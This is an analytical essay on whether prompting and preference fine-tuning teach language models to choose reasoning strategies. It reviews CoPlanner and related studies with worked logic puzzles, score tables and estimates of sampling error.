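# Do chain-of-thought prompting and preference fine-tuning teach language models to choose a strategy, or only to follow instructions?

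## What the question asks and how it can be tested

Large language models generate text piece by piece, predicting each piece from the text before it. People use them to solve problems in logic, mathematics and programming, usually by having them write out their reasoning before answering. Such problems are often easy to solve with one approach and hard with another. A strategy is a general approach, such as breaking the problem into parts, eliminating options, or assuming the opposite of a claim and looking for a contradiction. It is an open question whether the usual ways of prompting and training these models teach them to choose a suitable strategy, or only to carry out one that someone else has named.

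*Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wisniewski and colleagues, 2025) uses the following puzzle as an example. Each of three people, A, B and C, either always tells the truth or always lies. A says that if C is a truth-teller, then B is a liar. B says that A is a truth-teller if and only if C is a liar. C says that A is a truth-teller. Which of them are truth-tellers, and which are liars?

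Suppose the prompt tells the model to "solve it by assuming A lies and looking for a contradiction". The remaining steps are nearly mechanical. If A lies, A's statement is false, so B and C must both tell the truth. But C says A tells the truth, which contradicts the assumption. A therefore tells the truth, so C does too, and A's statement then implies that B is a liar.

Now suppose the request is "decide how to solve it". The model could check all eight combinations, or it could start from A, as above. It could also start from C, whose claim implies that A and C are the same type. That makes B's statement false, and the rest follows in two lines. Every route gives the same answer, but they differ in length and in the number of chances for a mistake. With six people, the first route would involve checking 64 combinations.

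Instruction following means using an approach the prompt asks for. In strategy selection, the model decides on an approach itself, before starting or partway through. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) describes this as choosing an approach suited to the demands of the task. If a model writes a flawless proof by contradiction on request, that is no evidence that it would have chosen contradiction without being asked.

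A model can have either ability without the other, and it may also apply a strategy where it doesn't fit. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of riddles. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday; the trick is that Friday is the name of his horse. When the last word is changed to Monday, the riddle has no trick and requires only counting. Nine models answered 84.9% of the genuine riddles correctly and 50.7% of the altered ones, and most of their errors on the altered ones came from looking for a trick. None of the models used an extended reasoning mode, and the prompt asked for a one-sentence explanation, so these figures are for quick answers.

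The experiment behind the question is CoPlanner, by Wang, Ye and colleagues. *Cooperative Strategic Planning Enhances Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) describes how it divides the work between a planner and a solver. The planner picks a strategy from a list of nine (a tenth option ends the session) and turns it into a hint for the problem at hand. The solver carries out one step, and the planner reads the result before it writes the next hint. The planner learns from the solver's replies and earns its reward when the solver's final answer is right, so the two are partners. "Strategic" does not have its game theory meaning of trying to outwit an opponent here, because these experiments have no opponents.

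### What each kind of training imitates or rewards

In pretraining, the first stage, developers adjust a network to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) across an enormous body of existing text, so the model imitates what people wrote. Some of that text records a choice of strategy. For example, some proofs open with "suppose the contrary", and a model that predicts those words for the right problems has learned something about when the method fits. But the text mostly leaves out the search that came before the solution. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, point to a question from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad about a line that turns from point to point like a windmill. Its solution takes a few sentences and is easy to find online, yet only a handful of the 600 or so contestants solved it. Most tried standard methods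 that don't work on this problem, and people rarely write down such failed attempts. This theory is about hard problems, and Xiang and colleagues grant that for school algebra, the textbook solution does show how to reach the answer.

Supervised fine-tuning continues the imitation on a smaller set of chosen examples. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early family of instruction-following models, to reproduce good responses that contractors had written to prompts. A demonstration may well contain a sensible choice of approach, but the model does not see the same problem tackled badly, and nothing marks the choice as the part that mattered.

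Chain-of-thought prompting involves no training, so the model receives no reward and its weights do not change. The user shows the model some worked examples, or adds "let's think step by step", and the model writes intermediate steps before its answer. The benefit can still be large. Xiang and colleagues give an algebraic expression that simplifies to 1, which GPT-4o and the Claude models of the time never got right when answering directly but could work out in steps. Writing the steps lets the model do more computation before it answers. The steps would help with strategy selection only if the model used some of them to compare approaches, and the standard phrase does not include an instruction to do that.

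Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of responses rather than on examples to imitate. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to rank several responses to the same prompt. They trained a second network, the reward model, to predict those rankings, and then adjusted the language model towards responses that the reward model scored highly. Each response receives a single score as a whole. A well-chosen strategy can raise that score if it leads to a visibly better answer, but so can a clear layout, and the score does not separate the two effects. The contractors also probably had few occasions to compare strategies, because nearly half of the prompts used to train the reward model asked for generated text such as stories, and none of the ten prompt categories was mathematics or logic.

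Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same sort of judgements but skips the reward model. It takes pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. RLHF and DPO are the main forms of preference fine-tuning. In DPO, the choice of strategy affects training only when the two responses in a pair differ in strategy. This limit comes more from the usual data than from the method, because someone could build pairs that differ in strategy and little else, and DPO would then reward the choice directly.

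Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards uses an automatic check instead of human preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, keeps the RLHF set-up but replaces the reward model with a check that gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. The check can also be a set of hidden tests that a program has to pass, an example from the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025). Here too, the choice of strategy is not rewarded directly, so a lucky guess earns the same reward as a proof that ends in the same number.

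Such training can still teach selection. If a strategy succeeds more often on one kind of problem, it is rewarded more often there, and training strengthens the match. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) showed this in a small model in *Select and Improve*. They used imitation to teach it two ways of doing arithmetic in an unfamiliar number system: forwards from the starting value, or backwards from the result. After imitation, the model picked between them at random. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, it worked forwards on the problems that suited this and backwards on the others, with at least 95% accuracy on both kinds. The same could in principle happen under preference fine-tuning, if the people who judge responses favour correct ones. Settling the question therefore takes an experiment, because inspecting what a training method rewards is not enough.

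### The claim and the comparisons that test it

Wang and colleagues drew a conclusion with three parts:

- Chain-of-thought prompting does not enable a model to pick the right strategy.
- Fine-tuning and RLHF do not give it that ability either. Models trained this way, they write, "excel at following concrete instructions but struggle with strategic thinking".
- Reinforcement learning in interaction with a solver does give a planner that ability.

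Their evidence against prompting was that a planner prompted to choose a strategy often did no better than one that picked at random. This is the right comparison for that part of the claim because only the source of the choice changes, while the solver, the list of strategies, the way hints are written and the number of rounds stay the same. If the prompted choices carry useful information about the problem, they should lead to higher scores than random choices.

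The part of the question about preference fine-tuning needs a different experiment, one that compares a tuned model with its base model. Wang and colleagues did not run it. Both of their models, Mistral 7B Instruct and LLaMA 3 8B Instruct, were already instruction-tuned. A poor score from such a model is evidence that it lacked the skill after tuning, but does not show whether the base model would have chosen better or worse. Even with a base model, the comparison could be unfair. The base model may fail only because it does not respond properly to the request to choose, and a gain after tuning would then reflect better instruction following. One way to avoid this problem is to leave out the request and record which strategy each model uses.

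For the part about reinforcement learning, the trained planner has to beat both random choice and prompted choice. Beating only the prompted planner would mean little if that planner does worse than chance, and a win over random choice alone would not show that training added anything to what the model could already do when prompted. CoPlanner keeps its language models frozen and trains only two small networks, one that picks the strategy and one that estimates future reward, so better execution by the solver cannot explain a gain. However, the trained planner was trained on problems from the same collection as the test, and the prompted planner was not.

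### A floor and an upper bound

Choosing the strategy at random gives a useful baseline because the solver still gets everything else a planner provides. Hints and extra rounds may help a solver whatever they contain, and if we compared the planner with a model working alone, we would wrongly attribute that help to the planner's judgement.

Scoring above chance does not show that a model chooses its strategy to suit each puzzle. Suppose that 80 of 100 puzzles can be solved only by elimination and the other 20 only by contradiction. Choosing between the two strategies at random solves 50 on average. Always using elimination solves 80, and using it four times in five without reading the puzzle solves 68 on average. A model that always uses contradiction solves only 20, and a score that far below chance indicates a fixed preference for the wrong strategy rather than random behaviour.

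Careful studies therefore add other baselines. *SeLMRoute* (2026), which concerns the choice between models rather than strategies, compares its results with random choice and with always using the single best model. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) includes a baseline that picks at random in the proportions found in its training data. The most direct test is in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), in which Oota, Herrera and colleagues asked three open-weight models to pick one of four ways of planning for tasks such as web browsing and software repair. They then shuffled each model's picks among the tasks, which preserves how often the model picks each way of planning but removes any fit between pick and task. In the invented example, shuffling would bring a perfect selector down from 100 to 68. In the real data, the actual picks did between 2.5 percentage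 points worse and 0.9 points better than the shuffled ones, and no difference was distinguishable from chance.

Oracle selection is at the other end. Zhang and colleagues count a problem as solved if at least one of the strategies they prompted for produced the right answer. No method of choosing among those same recorded attempts can do better, so the figure is an upper bound. The bound is often very loose, because the oracle gets several tries and its selection is made after the outcomes are known. *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (Chen, 2026) gives the example of ten models that each have a 10% chance of answering a question correctly. If their successes are independent, the oracle scores 65.1%, even though no model suits the question better than any other and committing to any one of them would succeed only 10% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to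 ten strategies.

Retrying the same method can show how much of an oracle's lead is luck. On a set of simulated household tasks, Oota and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded 91.8% of the time with its best single planning method and 95.3% with oracle selection among all four methods. Three attempts with the best single method reached 97.8%, which more than closed the gap. Even a perfect selector therefore had little to gain on those tasks, so a model's failure to select a method there is weak evidence that it cannot select one.

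## Prompted choice of strategy compared with random choice

The planner in CoPlanner chooses from a list of ten one-sentence instructions. Five describe a kind of reasoning: deduction, induction, abduction (make an educated guess, then verify it), analogy and contradiction. Four describe a way to work on a problem: decomposition, enumeration (go through all the candidates), elimination (rule out the wrong ones) and reflection (check earlier results and correct them). The planner uses the tenth, "finish", to get the solver's answer.

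The planner's language model writes the hint using the problem, the solver's work so far and the chosen instruction. It is prompted to leave its own reasoning and any results out of the hint.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a question about which of four conclusions follows from three facts about a seminar. At least five young teachers are female, at least six female teachers are over middle age, and at least seven young women are teachers. When the strategy is deduction, the first hint is to combine the first two facts, and the solver gets at least 11 female teachers. The next hint is to find how many young female teachers there must be to satisfy all the conditions. The third fact raises that number from five to seven, so the solver arrives at 13, which is one of the options.

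Each round consists of one hint and one step. The main experiments allowed at most two rounds before the solver had to answer, so the planner made only one or two choices per problem. This narrow test of planning does not show whether a model could make a long plan and keep to it.

Wang and colleagues compared three planners that had received no training for the task:

- Random choice draws a strategy from the list by chance.
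- Prompted choice asks the language model which strategy is best. Wang and colleagues call this the "CoT policy", which is easy to confuse with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, where the model solves the problem alone.
- Tree-of-thought choice tries out three random hints in each round. The model grades each hint for rationality, relevance and clarity, and grades the resulting step for correctness and consistency. The hint with the best average wins. This took about three times as long to run as CoPlanner with its trained planner.

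The problems came from two collections of multiple-choice questions. LogiQA tests logical reasoning, and its questions fall into five overlapping categories, such as conditional reasoning ("if") and disjunctive reasoning ("or"). Wang and colleagues kept only questions that belong to more than three categories, which left 203 test questions. BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) is a set of tasks that were difficult for earlier language models. Wang and colleagues used the 16 English tasks with more than two answer options, and report taking 200 test questions from each, or 3,200 in all. One task is to rank golfers from clues about who finished above whom. Others are to track objects as people swap them, or to recommend a film.

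The two models, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 and LLaMA 3 8B Instruct, are small for language models, with about 7 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network).

### The scores and their sampling error

The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly. In the first three rows, the model works alone. "Few-shot" means the prompt includes worked examples.

| Method | Mistral, LogiQA | Mistral, BBH | LLaMA, LogiQA | LLaMA, BBH |
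|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 36.9 | 38.1 | 49.3 | 44.0 |
| Few-shot prompting | 41.4 | 38.9 | 43.8 | 47.4 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 39.9 | 37.5 | 45.8 | 47.5 |
| Random choice | 39.4 | 38.8 | 42.9 | 48.6 |
| Prompted choice | 36.9 | 36.9 | 45.3 | 41.9 |
| Tree-of-thought choice | 42.4 | 40.9 | 38.9 | 40.1 |

Random choice did better than prompted choice in three of the four columns and worse for LLaMA on LogiQA. The table has no error bars, but the scores and the number of questions are enough to estimate them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats test questions as a random sample from a larger population, so a score *p* on *n* questions has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For random choice with Mistral on LogiQA, this is √(0.394 × 0.606 / 203), or 3.4 percentage points. If two scores are independent, the standard error of the gap between them is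 the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which here is 4.8 points. A gap usually has to be about twice its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

The figure of 4.8 points is probably too cautious, because both planners faced the same questions, and a question that is hard for both lowers both scores without changing the gap. An exact calculation would need the results for each question, which are not available, so I use a rule of thumb instead. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Sida Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many tests, the standard error of the gap between two models was about the same as that of one model's score. The next table gives each gap in standard errors, first by the cautious method and then by the rule of thumb.

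| Model and test | Random minus prompted | In questions | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, LogiQA | +2.5 points | 5 of 203 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| LLaMA, LogiQA | −2.4 points | 5 of 203 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Mistral, BBH | +1.9 points | about 61 of 3,200 | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| LLaMA, BBH | +6.7 points | about 214 of 3,200 | 5.4 to 7.6 |

The two LogiQA gaps are well within sampling error. Random choice answered 80 questions correctly with Mistral and 87 with LLaMA, and prompted choice answered 75 and 92, so the gaps cancel out and each method totals 167 out of 406. Even if the planners' results differed on only five questions per model, and the same planner was right on all five, chance would produce a split that lopsided one time in 16. A test of this size could reliably detect only a gap of about 14 questions or more.

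On BBH, the Mistral gap is borderline and the LLaMA gap is far too large to be luck. Even with half as many questions, the LLaMA gap would be nearly four standard errors by the cautious method. But this calculation applies only to new questions from the same 16 tasks. Generalising to new tasks is harder, because questions within a task are similar and a planner may do badly on all of them for the same reason. Miller found that accounting for groups of related questions tripled the standard error on one popular reading test. A correction of that size would reduce the LLaMA gap to about two standard errors. Wang and colleagues give one combined score for the 16 tasks, so it is unclear whether the loss is spread evenly or comes from a few tasks.

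BBH is also an imperfect test of strategy. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a harder replacement for BBH, notes that most BBH problems need only a few steps of reasoning and that some have shortcuts. In the geometric shapes task, one of the 16 here, the answer is "triangle" whenever the description of the drawing contains three line commands. A model that has learned this pattern can answer correctly whatever strategy the planner suggests.

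Compared with random choice, prompted choice had two ties, one borderline loss and one clear loss. These results show that asking these models to pick a strategy gave no dependable benefit. The evidence that they pick worse than chance is weaker and rests mainly on LLaMA's BBH score.

The tree-of-thought results are mixed. With Mistral, the method scored 2.1 points above random choice on BBH, another borderline gap. With LLaMA, it scored 8.5 points below, well outside sampling error. Wang and colleagues attribute this instability to the method relying heavily on the model to grade its own work. The method also tests foresight less than prompted choice does, because the model is shown what each hint leads to before it chooses.

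The solver may have done better without a planner in some cases. LLaMA answered 100 of the 203 LogiQA questions correctly with direct prompting, 92 with prompted choice and 87 with random choice. These gaps are also within sampling error, but there is no evidence here that the hints helped. Wang and colleagues suggest that a poor hint can make a capable model abandon a correct answer. On BBH, however, LLaMA scored 4.6 points higher with random choice than with direct prompting, a gap of more than three standard errors. Hints and an extra round apparently helped there, even though the strategies were picked at random.

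### The preference for enumeration

The prompted planner chose enumeration almost half the time on LogiQA, while a random draw from the ten entries would select it one time in ten. Wang and colleagues suggest that the multiple-choice format encourages this because checking each option in turn is always possible.

A fixed preference like this could explain a score below chance. But the count is for LogiQA, where the two planners tied, and it appears to describe Mistral, the default model in that part of the analysis. Wang and colleagues report no such count for LLaMA on BBH, where the clear loss occurred.

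Variety is another possible explanation. With two rounds, a random planner nearly always suggests two different strategies, while a planner that favours enumeration may suggest it twice, in which case the second hint adds little, whether or not enumeration suits the problem. The random planner may also stop early more often. If its draw covers all ten entries, about one session in ten ends before the solver gets a real hint. The shuffling test that Oota and colleagues used would help settle this.

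*TypedThinker* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), which has the same first author as CoPlanner, tested the same two models and a third, Qwen 2 7B. The researchers asked each model to choose deductive, inductive, abductive or analogical reasoning, or none of these, and then to solve the problem that way. The model chose "none" more than 60% of the time. When it chose a type, it picked deduction in over half the cases, but deduction had worked in sampling for only 34% of those problems.

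The effect on accuracy was small for the two models that CoPlanner also used. Averaged over LogiQA, BBH and two sets of mathematics problems, Mistral scored 32.5% when it chose a type first and 31.8% with ordinary few-shot prompting. LLaMA scored 42.3% and 42.8%, respectively. Qwen improved from 52.1% with few-shot prompting to 57.3% when it chose a type first, mostly on school mathematics. Qwen's gain is some evidence against a general failure, but the experiment did not include a random choice of type, so the gain might come from the extra instructions. The gain also disappeared when each method took a majority vote over five answers.

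Larger models also have habits of this kind. *Mitigating Strategy-Selection Bias in Reasoning for More Effective Test-Time Scaling* (2025) examines how a model divides its attempts among the strategies that would solve a problem, and calls a lopsided division "strategy-selection bias". For each of three competition problems, OpenAI's o3 sorted 500 solutions from GPT-4o-mini by strategy. Such a bias need not lower accuracy, because every strategy in the comparison leads to the right answer. It matters more when the model often makes mistakes with the strategy it favours.

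There may also have been little to gain from choosing well, as on the household tasks in Oota and colleagues' experiment. Wang and colleagues do not report how well each strategy did on its own, or how many problems at least one strategy solved.

*TypedThinker* offers a partial answer. Wang, Ma and colleagues had Mistral try each problem ten times with each type of reasoning, and found that every type solved some problems that no other type did. They took this as a sign that the right type matters. Some of these differences must be due to luck, as with oracle selection. If each attempt at a problem has a 3% chance of success whichever type the model uses, and the model makes ten attempts with each of four types, exactly one type will solve the problem about 42% of the time.

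### The puzzle about counterfeit goods

Wang and colleagues use a LogiQA puzzle to show how a bad choice of strategy leads to a wrong answer. A, B and C each sell a product, and exactly one of the products is counterfeit. Each seller makes two statements:

- A: "My product is genuine, and B's is counterfeit."
- B: "My product is genuine, and C's is counterfeit."
- C: "B's product is genuine, and A's is counterfeit."

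One seller told the truth twice, one lied twice, and one told one truth and one lie. Who sells the counterfeit?

There are only three possibilities for the counterfeit product, so we can check them all:

| Counterfeit product | A's statements | B's statements | C's statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's | false, false | true, false | true, true |
| B's | true, true | false, false | false, false |
| C's | true, false | true, true | true, false |

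Only the first row has one truthful seller, one liar and one who mixed the two, so A sells the counterfeit.

The prompted planner also chose this method, enumeration, but its hint was to consider who was telling the truth, a half-truth or lies. There are six ways to assign those roles, and for each one the solver still has to work out which product is counterfeit. The solver lost track and concluded that the culprit was B. The planner chose enumeration again, the solver repeated its conclusion, and the final answer was "not sure".

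Wang and colleagues blame the choice of enumeration, which they consider inefficient for this puzzle. Their trained planner, by contrast, chose contradiction followed by reflection and got the right answer. But contradiction takes about as much work here. We would assume that A told the truth twice, find that B and C then both lied twice, reject the assumption, and do the same for B. Enumeration failed because of what was enumerated, which was determined by the hint rather than by the name of the strategy.

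The correct answer is not good evidence for the trained planner either. In the shortened transcript, the solver concludes that the statements are consistent if A is telling the truth, and then answers "A". But A lied twice. If A had told the truth, the counterfeit would be B's, as in the second row of the table. The solver probably reached the correct answer because it treated "A is truthful" as "the answer is A".

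Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting produced the opposite mismatch. The model's flawed reasoning ended with the correct statement that A must be selling the counterfeit, but the model then gave B as its final answer. Wang and colleagues mark only the final answer, so their scores cannot reveal either kind of mismatch. With models this small, mistakes in carrying out a strategy may well outnumber mistakes in choosing one, and accuracy alone cannot distinguish between them.

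### What the hint contributes

Wang and colleagues also tested removing the hints, using Mistral and their trained planner. With only the general instruction for the chosen strategy, the solver scored 39.4% on LogiQA and 35.4% on BBH. With a hint for the specific problem, it scored 44.3% and 40.7%. The general instruction alone scored lowest of the four versions tested on both collections. The LogiQA difference is ten questions and could be due to chance, but the BBH difference is more than four standard errors.

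On BBH, the hint seems to have mattered more than the choice of strategy. Mistral scored 38.8% with a random strategy and a hint, 3.4 points more than with a trained choice and no hint.

When the strategy is chosen at random, the language model still decides how to apply it, such as what to enumerate, which assumption to test, or which facts to combine first. A good part of what people usually call planning happens at that stage, whether the choice of strategy is random or prompted. A tie between the two therefore shows that the model's choice from the list did not measurably improve the hint, but it does not show that the model is unable to plan.

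The two remaining versions make the list itself look less useful. In one, the model wrote a hint for each strategy and a trained network picked one, which scored 40.4% on LogiQA and 37.7% on BBH. In the other, the model wrote ten hints without being given any strategy, and the scores were slightly higher, at 41.4% and 39.4%. Wang and colleagues suggest that current models may not be capable enough to follow a specific strategy when they plan.

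If that is right, it complicates their larger claim that models are good at following instructions and bad at strategy. These models could apparently follow a concrete hint, such as "combine the first two facts", but had trouble turning the name of a strategy into such a hint. Random and prompted choice would then score about the same even if the model could identify the best strategy, because the strategy's name would have little effect on the hint. CoPlanner does not separately measure whether the solver did what the strategy called for. Zhang and colleagues later checked this directly.

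### The conclusion about fine-tuning and human feedback

Wang and colleagues infer from these scores that language models "do not gain the capability of high-level planning" through fine-tuning or RLHF alone. They did not test a base model, although Meta had released the pretrained LLaMA 3 8B together with the tuned version.

The inference also assumes that both models had received the kinds of training it mentions. LLaMA 3 8B Instruct clearly had. Meta (2024) describes using supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling (generating several responses and keeping the best), DPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm commonly used in RLHF. NVIDIA's *Meta Llama 3 8B Instruct* describes the tuning as meant to match human preferences for "helpfulness and safety". That purpose does not require the model to name a suitable strategy on request.

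It is less clear how Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 was trained. Mistral AI's *La Plateforme* (2023), the announcement that accompanied the model, mentions fine-tuning and DPO among the techniques the company had worked on for its instruction-following models, but does not say which it used for this one. Microsoft's *mistralai-Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0-2* calls the model an "instruct fine-tuned" version of the base model, and NVIDIA adds that the fine-tuning used public collections of conversations. None of these descriptions mentions RLHF. If the model had only supervised fine-tuning, its scores are not evidence about human feedback.

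That leaves LLaMA's scores as the only evidence about RLHF. Prompted choice did slightly better than random choice on LogiQA and clearly worse on BBH, so only LLaMA's BBH result supports the claim that RLHF does not teach strategy selection.

Meta, however, reports that the same model, LLaMA 3, sometimes produced the right line of reasoning on questions it struggled with but failed to select it, and that training on preference rankings taught it to do so. Meta gives no figures for this, and the selection it describes is between whole solutions, where the better one may use a different strategy or simply contain fewer mistakes. Both accounts can still be true. Preference training might make a model more likely to start with an approach that works without making it better at picking the name of that approach from a list, and CoPlanner tests only the second ability.

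Both models are small and now old. Mistral AI released its model in December 2023, and Meta released LLaMA 3 in April 2024. Even then, larger models were far more accurate on these problems. Wang, Ma and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 100 questions from each collection, and it answered 76% correctly on LogiQA and 84% on BBH without any help in choosing a strategy. A finding about models that get more than half of the questions wrong may not apply to a model as accurate as GPT-4o.

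In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) observed which strategy models use when nobody asks them to choose one. They gave models a table of trials showing which variables were on or off in each trial and what the outcome was. Two of the variables determined the outcome through a known logical rule, and the models had to find those two. A model could test one pair of variables at a time against all the trials, or go through the trials and rule out pairs as it went. The number of possible pairs rises from three with three variables to 120 with 16.

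Hu and colleagues gave the same basic prompt to two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-Next Thinking, and two instruction-tuned counterparts, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-Next Instruct. With very few variables, both kinds of model mostly tested pairs one by one, and they moved towards elimination as the number of variables grew. But the Qwen models hardly used elimination with any number of variables when the rule was that exactly one of the two variables had to be on, or that both had to be on or both off.

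This result suggests that larger instruction-tuned models can adapt their approach to a problem without being prompted to. But Hu and colleagues did not compare the models' choices with random ones or measure whether switching improved accuracy, so the result does not directly answer CoPlanner. Another language model labelled the strategies, and its labels matched human labels on 86% of a sample of 100. Problem size and the number of trials accounted for only a modest part of the variation in strategy. The experiment also had no base models, so the ability to switch could come from pretraining or any later stage.

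## Following a named strategy and choosing one, measured separately

CoPlanner's scores mix two abilities, choosing a strategy and carrying it out. Later experiments measure them separately.

Zhang and colleagues used four strategies that come from psychology. In 2002, Van der Henst, Yang and Johnson-Laird published a study in which people thought aloud while solving 12 logic problems about coloured marbles in a box. Here is a typical problem of this kind. There is a blue marble if and only if there is a white one. There is either a white marble or a red one, but not both. There is a red marble if and only if there is a pink one. Does it follow that if there is a blue marble, there is also a pink one? It does not, and a reasoner can show this in several ways:

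- **Supposition following** assumes something and traces the consequences. Suppose there is a blue marble. Then there is a white one, so there is no red one, and therefore no pink one.
- **Chain construction** links conditional statements end to end: if blue, then white; if white, then not red; if not red, then not pink.
- **The compound strategy** combines two statements into a new one and builds on the result. The first two premises give "if blue, then not red", and adding the third gives "if blue, then not pink".
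- **Concatenation** joins the premises into a single long statement and draws the conclusion from that.

The first three take nearly the same steps here, from blue to white to no red to no pink, and differ mainly in how the reasoner groups those steps. So we have less reason to expect one of them to succeed where another fails than we do with, for example, enumeration and contradiction.

Mondorf and Plank (2024), in *Comparing Inferential Strategies of Humans and Large Language Models in Deductive Reasoning*, gave the 12 marble problems to five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning but named no strategy. Two annotators labelled the strategies in 60 responses from each model by hand. Zephyr 7B followed a supposition in 60% of its responses, and Llama 2 70B built a chain in 50%. Mistral 7B Instruct, one of the two models in CoPlanner, used suppositions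 and compound conclusions each in 35% of its responses. Zephyr is another version of Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on AI feedback, so the difference between them suggests that fine-tuning can change which strategies a model uses.

Mistral's frequent use of suppositions may have led to more mistakes, as the CoPlanner planner's preference for enumeration may have. Mondorf and Plank found that Mistral used suppositions as much as any other strategy, even though it often made mistakes when it followed one and tended to reason correctly when it built chains or compound conclusions. But they did not have the model try different strategies on the same problem, so it may have used suppositions more on the harder problems.

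Their results also show that final answers reveal little about reasoning. Each question had a true-or-false answer, and all five models got between 40% and 57% right, about what guessing would achieve. But the share of responses with sound reasoning ranged from 0% for Llama 2 7B to 32% for Llama 2 70B.

### Following the four strategies on request

Zhang and colleagues told models which strategy to use. They tried giving a definition of the strategy on its own, with a template to fill in, and with a list of abstract steps. The version with steps worked best in spot checks, so they used it throughout.

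Zhang and colleagues tested Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, and R1-Distill, a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger reasoning model R1. The puzzles came from TruthQuest, a set of 2,400 problems about truth-tellers and liars, each with three to six people. For each prompt, the researchers labelled 100 responses by hand. The table shows the percentage of responses that used each strategy, first when the prompt named no strategy and then when it named that strategy.

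| Strategy | Phi-4, none named | Phi-4, named | R1-Distill, none named | R1-Distill, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposition following | 88 | 99 | 64 | 81 |
| Chain construction | 12 | 61 | 11 | 53 |
| Compound strategy | 12 | 81 | 34 | 78 |
| Concatenation | 17 | 55 | 2 | 32 |

The effect of the instruction is the difference between the two columns for each model. Phi-4 used supposition following in 99% of responses when told to and 88% when not, so the instruction added only 11 points. It raised the use of chain construction by 49 points and of the compound strategy by 69. With 100 responses per prompt, sampling error could not produce increases that large.

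Both models could therefore follow a named strategy, though not reliably. When the prompt asked for concatenation, R1-Distill used it in only a third of its responses. The labels are also loose. For example, a response counts as compound if it reaches intermediate conclusions before the final one, as most careful reasoning does.

### Free choice and imposed strategies

Zhang and colleagues then compared accuracy on TruthQuest and on ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 puzzles in which the solver uses clues to work out facts such as who lives in which house and who owns which pet. R1-Distill solved only about 15% of the ZebraLogic puzzles, so they used Qwen3 8B instead for that set.

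The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved. The row for random choice is the average of the four strategies' scores, which is the expected score of a planner that picks one of the four prompts at random.

| Prompt | Phi-4, TruthQuest | Phi-4, ZebraLogic | R1-Distill, TruthQuest | Qwen3, ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No strategy named | 47.2 | 27.3 | 63.4 | 32.0 |
| Supposition following | 45.1 | 26.6 | 62.7 | 31.3 |
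| Chain construction | 49.0 | 25.1 | 62.5 | 32.0 |
| Compound strategy | 47.1 | 27.0 | 61.4 | 31.0 |
| Concatenation | 47.4 | 25.2 | 63.0 | 31.9 |
| Random choice (calculated) | 47.2 | 26.0 | 62.4 | 31.6 |
| Oracle selection | 82.9 | 37.7 | 90.1 | 36.4 |

When the models were free to choose a strategy, they did about as well as random choice would have. The largest advantage for free choice is 1.3 points, and none of the four differences is much more than one standard error. This agrees with the CoPlanner result, although the models here could solve the puzzle in any way and never had to pick a named strategy from a list.

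Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models cannot select the best strategy without further information. The tie between free choice and random choice is not enough to show this, because the two would also tie if all four strategies were equally good on every puzzle. The conclusion also depends on the last row of the table, which seems to show that a perfect selector would do far better.

The scores also compare prompts rather than strategies. Phi-4 scored highest on TruthQuest when prompted to use chain construction, at 49.0%, which was 3.9 points (at least 2.7 standard errors) above its score with the supposition-following prompt. But it built a chain in only 61% of the responses Zhang and colleagues checked, so that score partly reflects other strategies.

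On ZebraLogic, naming a strategy helped Phi-4 on smaller puzzles but hurt it on larger ones, a difference that the averages don't show. Phi-4 solved 58.6% of the smaller puzzles when no strategy was named and between 62.9% and 65.3% when one was. On the larger puzzles, it solved 15.1% with no strategy named and between 9.4% and 12.7% with one. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the step-by-step procedures ran into the limit on output length. If so, the losses are weak evidence of how well the strategies suit large puzzles.

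### How much of the oracle's lead is luck

With oracle selection, Phi-4 solved 82.9% of the TruthQuest puzzles, 34 points more than with its best single prompt. Luck alone could produce such a lead, as in Chen's example of the ten models. If each of four independent attempts has a 47% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.53⁴, or about 92%, which is higher than the oracle's score.

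Real attempts at the same puzzle are not independent in this way, because some puzzles are harder than others. Suppose that Phi-4 had a 54% chance of solving each of 87% of the puzzles and no chance of solving the rest, whichever strategy it used. It would then score 47% with any single strategy and 83% with oracle selection. Both match its actual scores, even though no strategy in this example suits any puzzle better than another.

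This calculation shows that the gap is not enough to determine whether the strategies are interchangeable or suit different puzzles, because a model of either kind could produce the same two scores.

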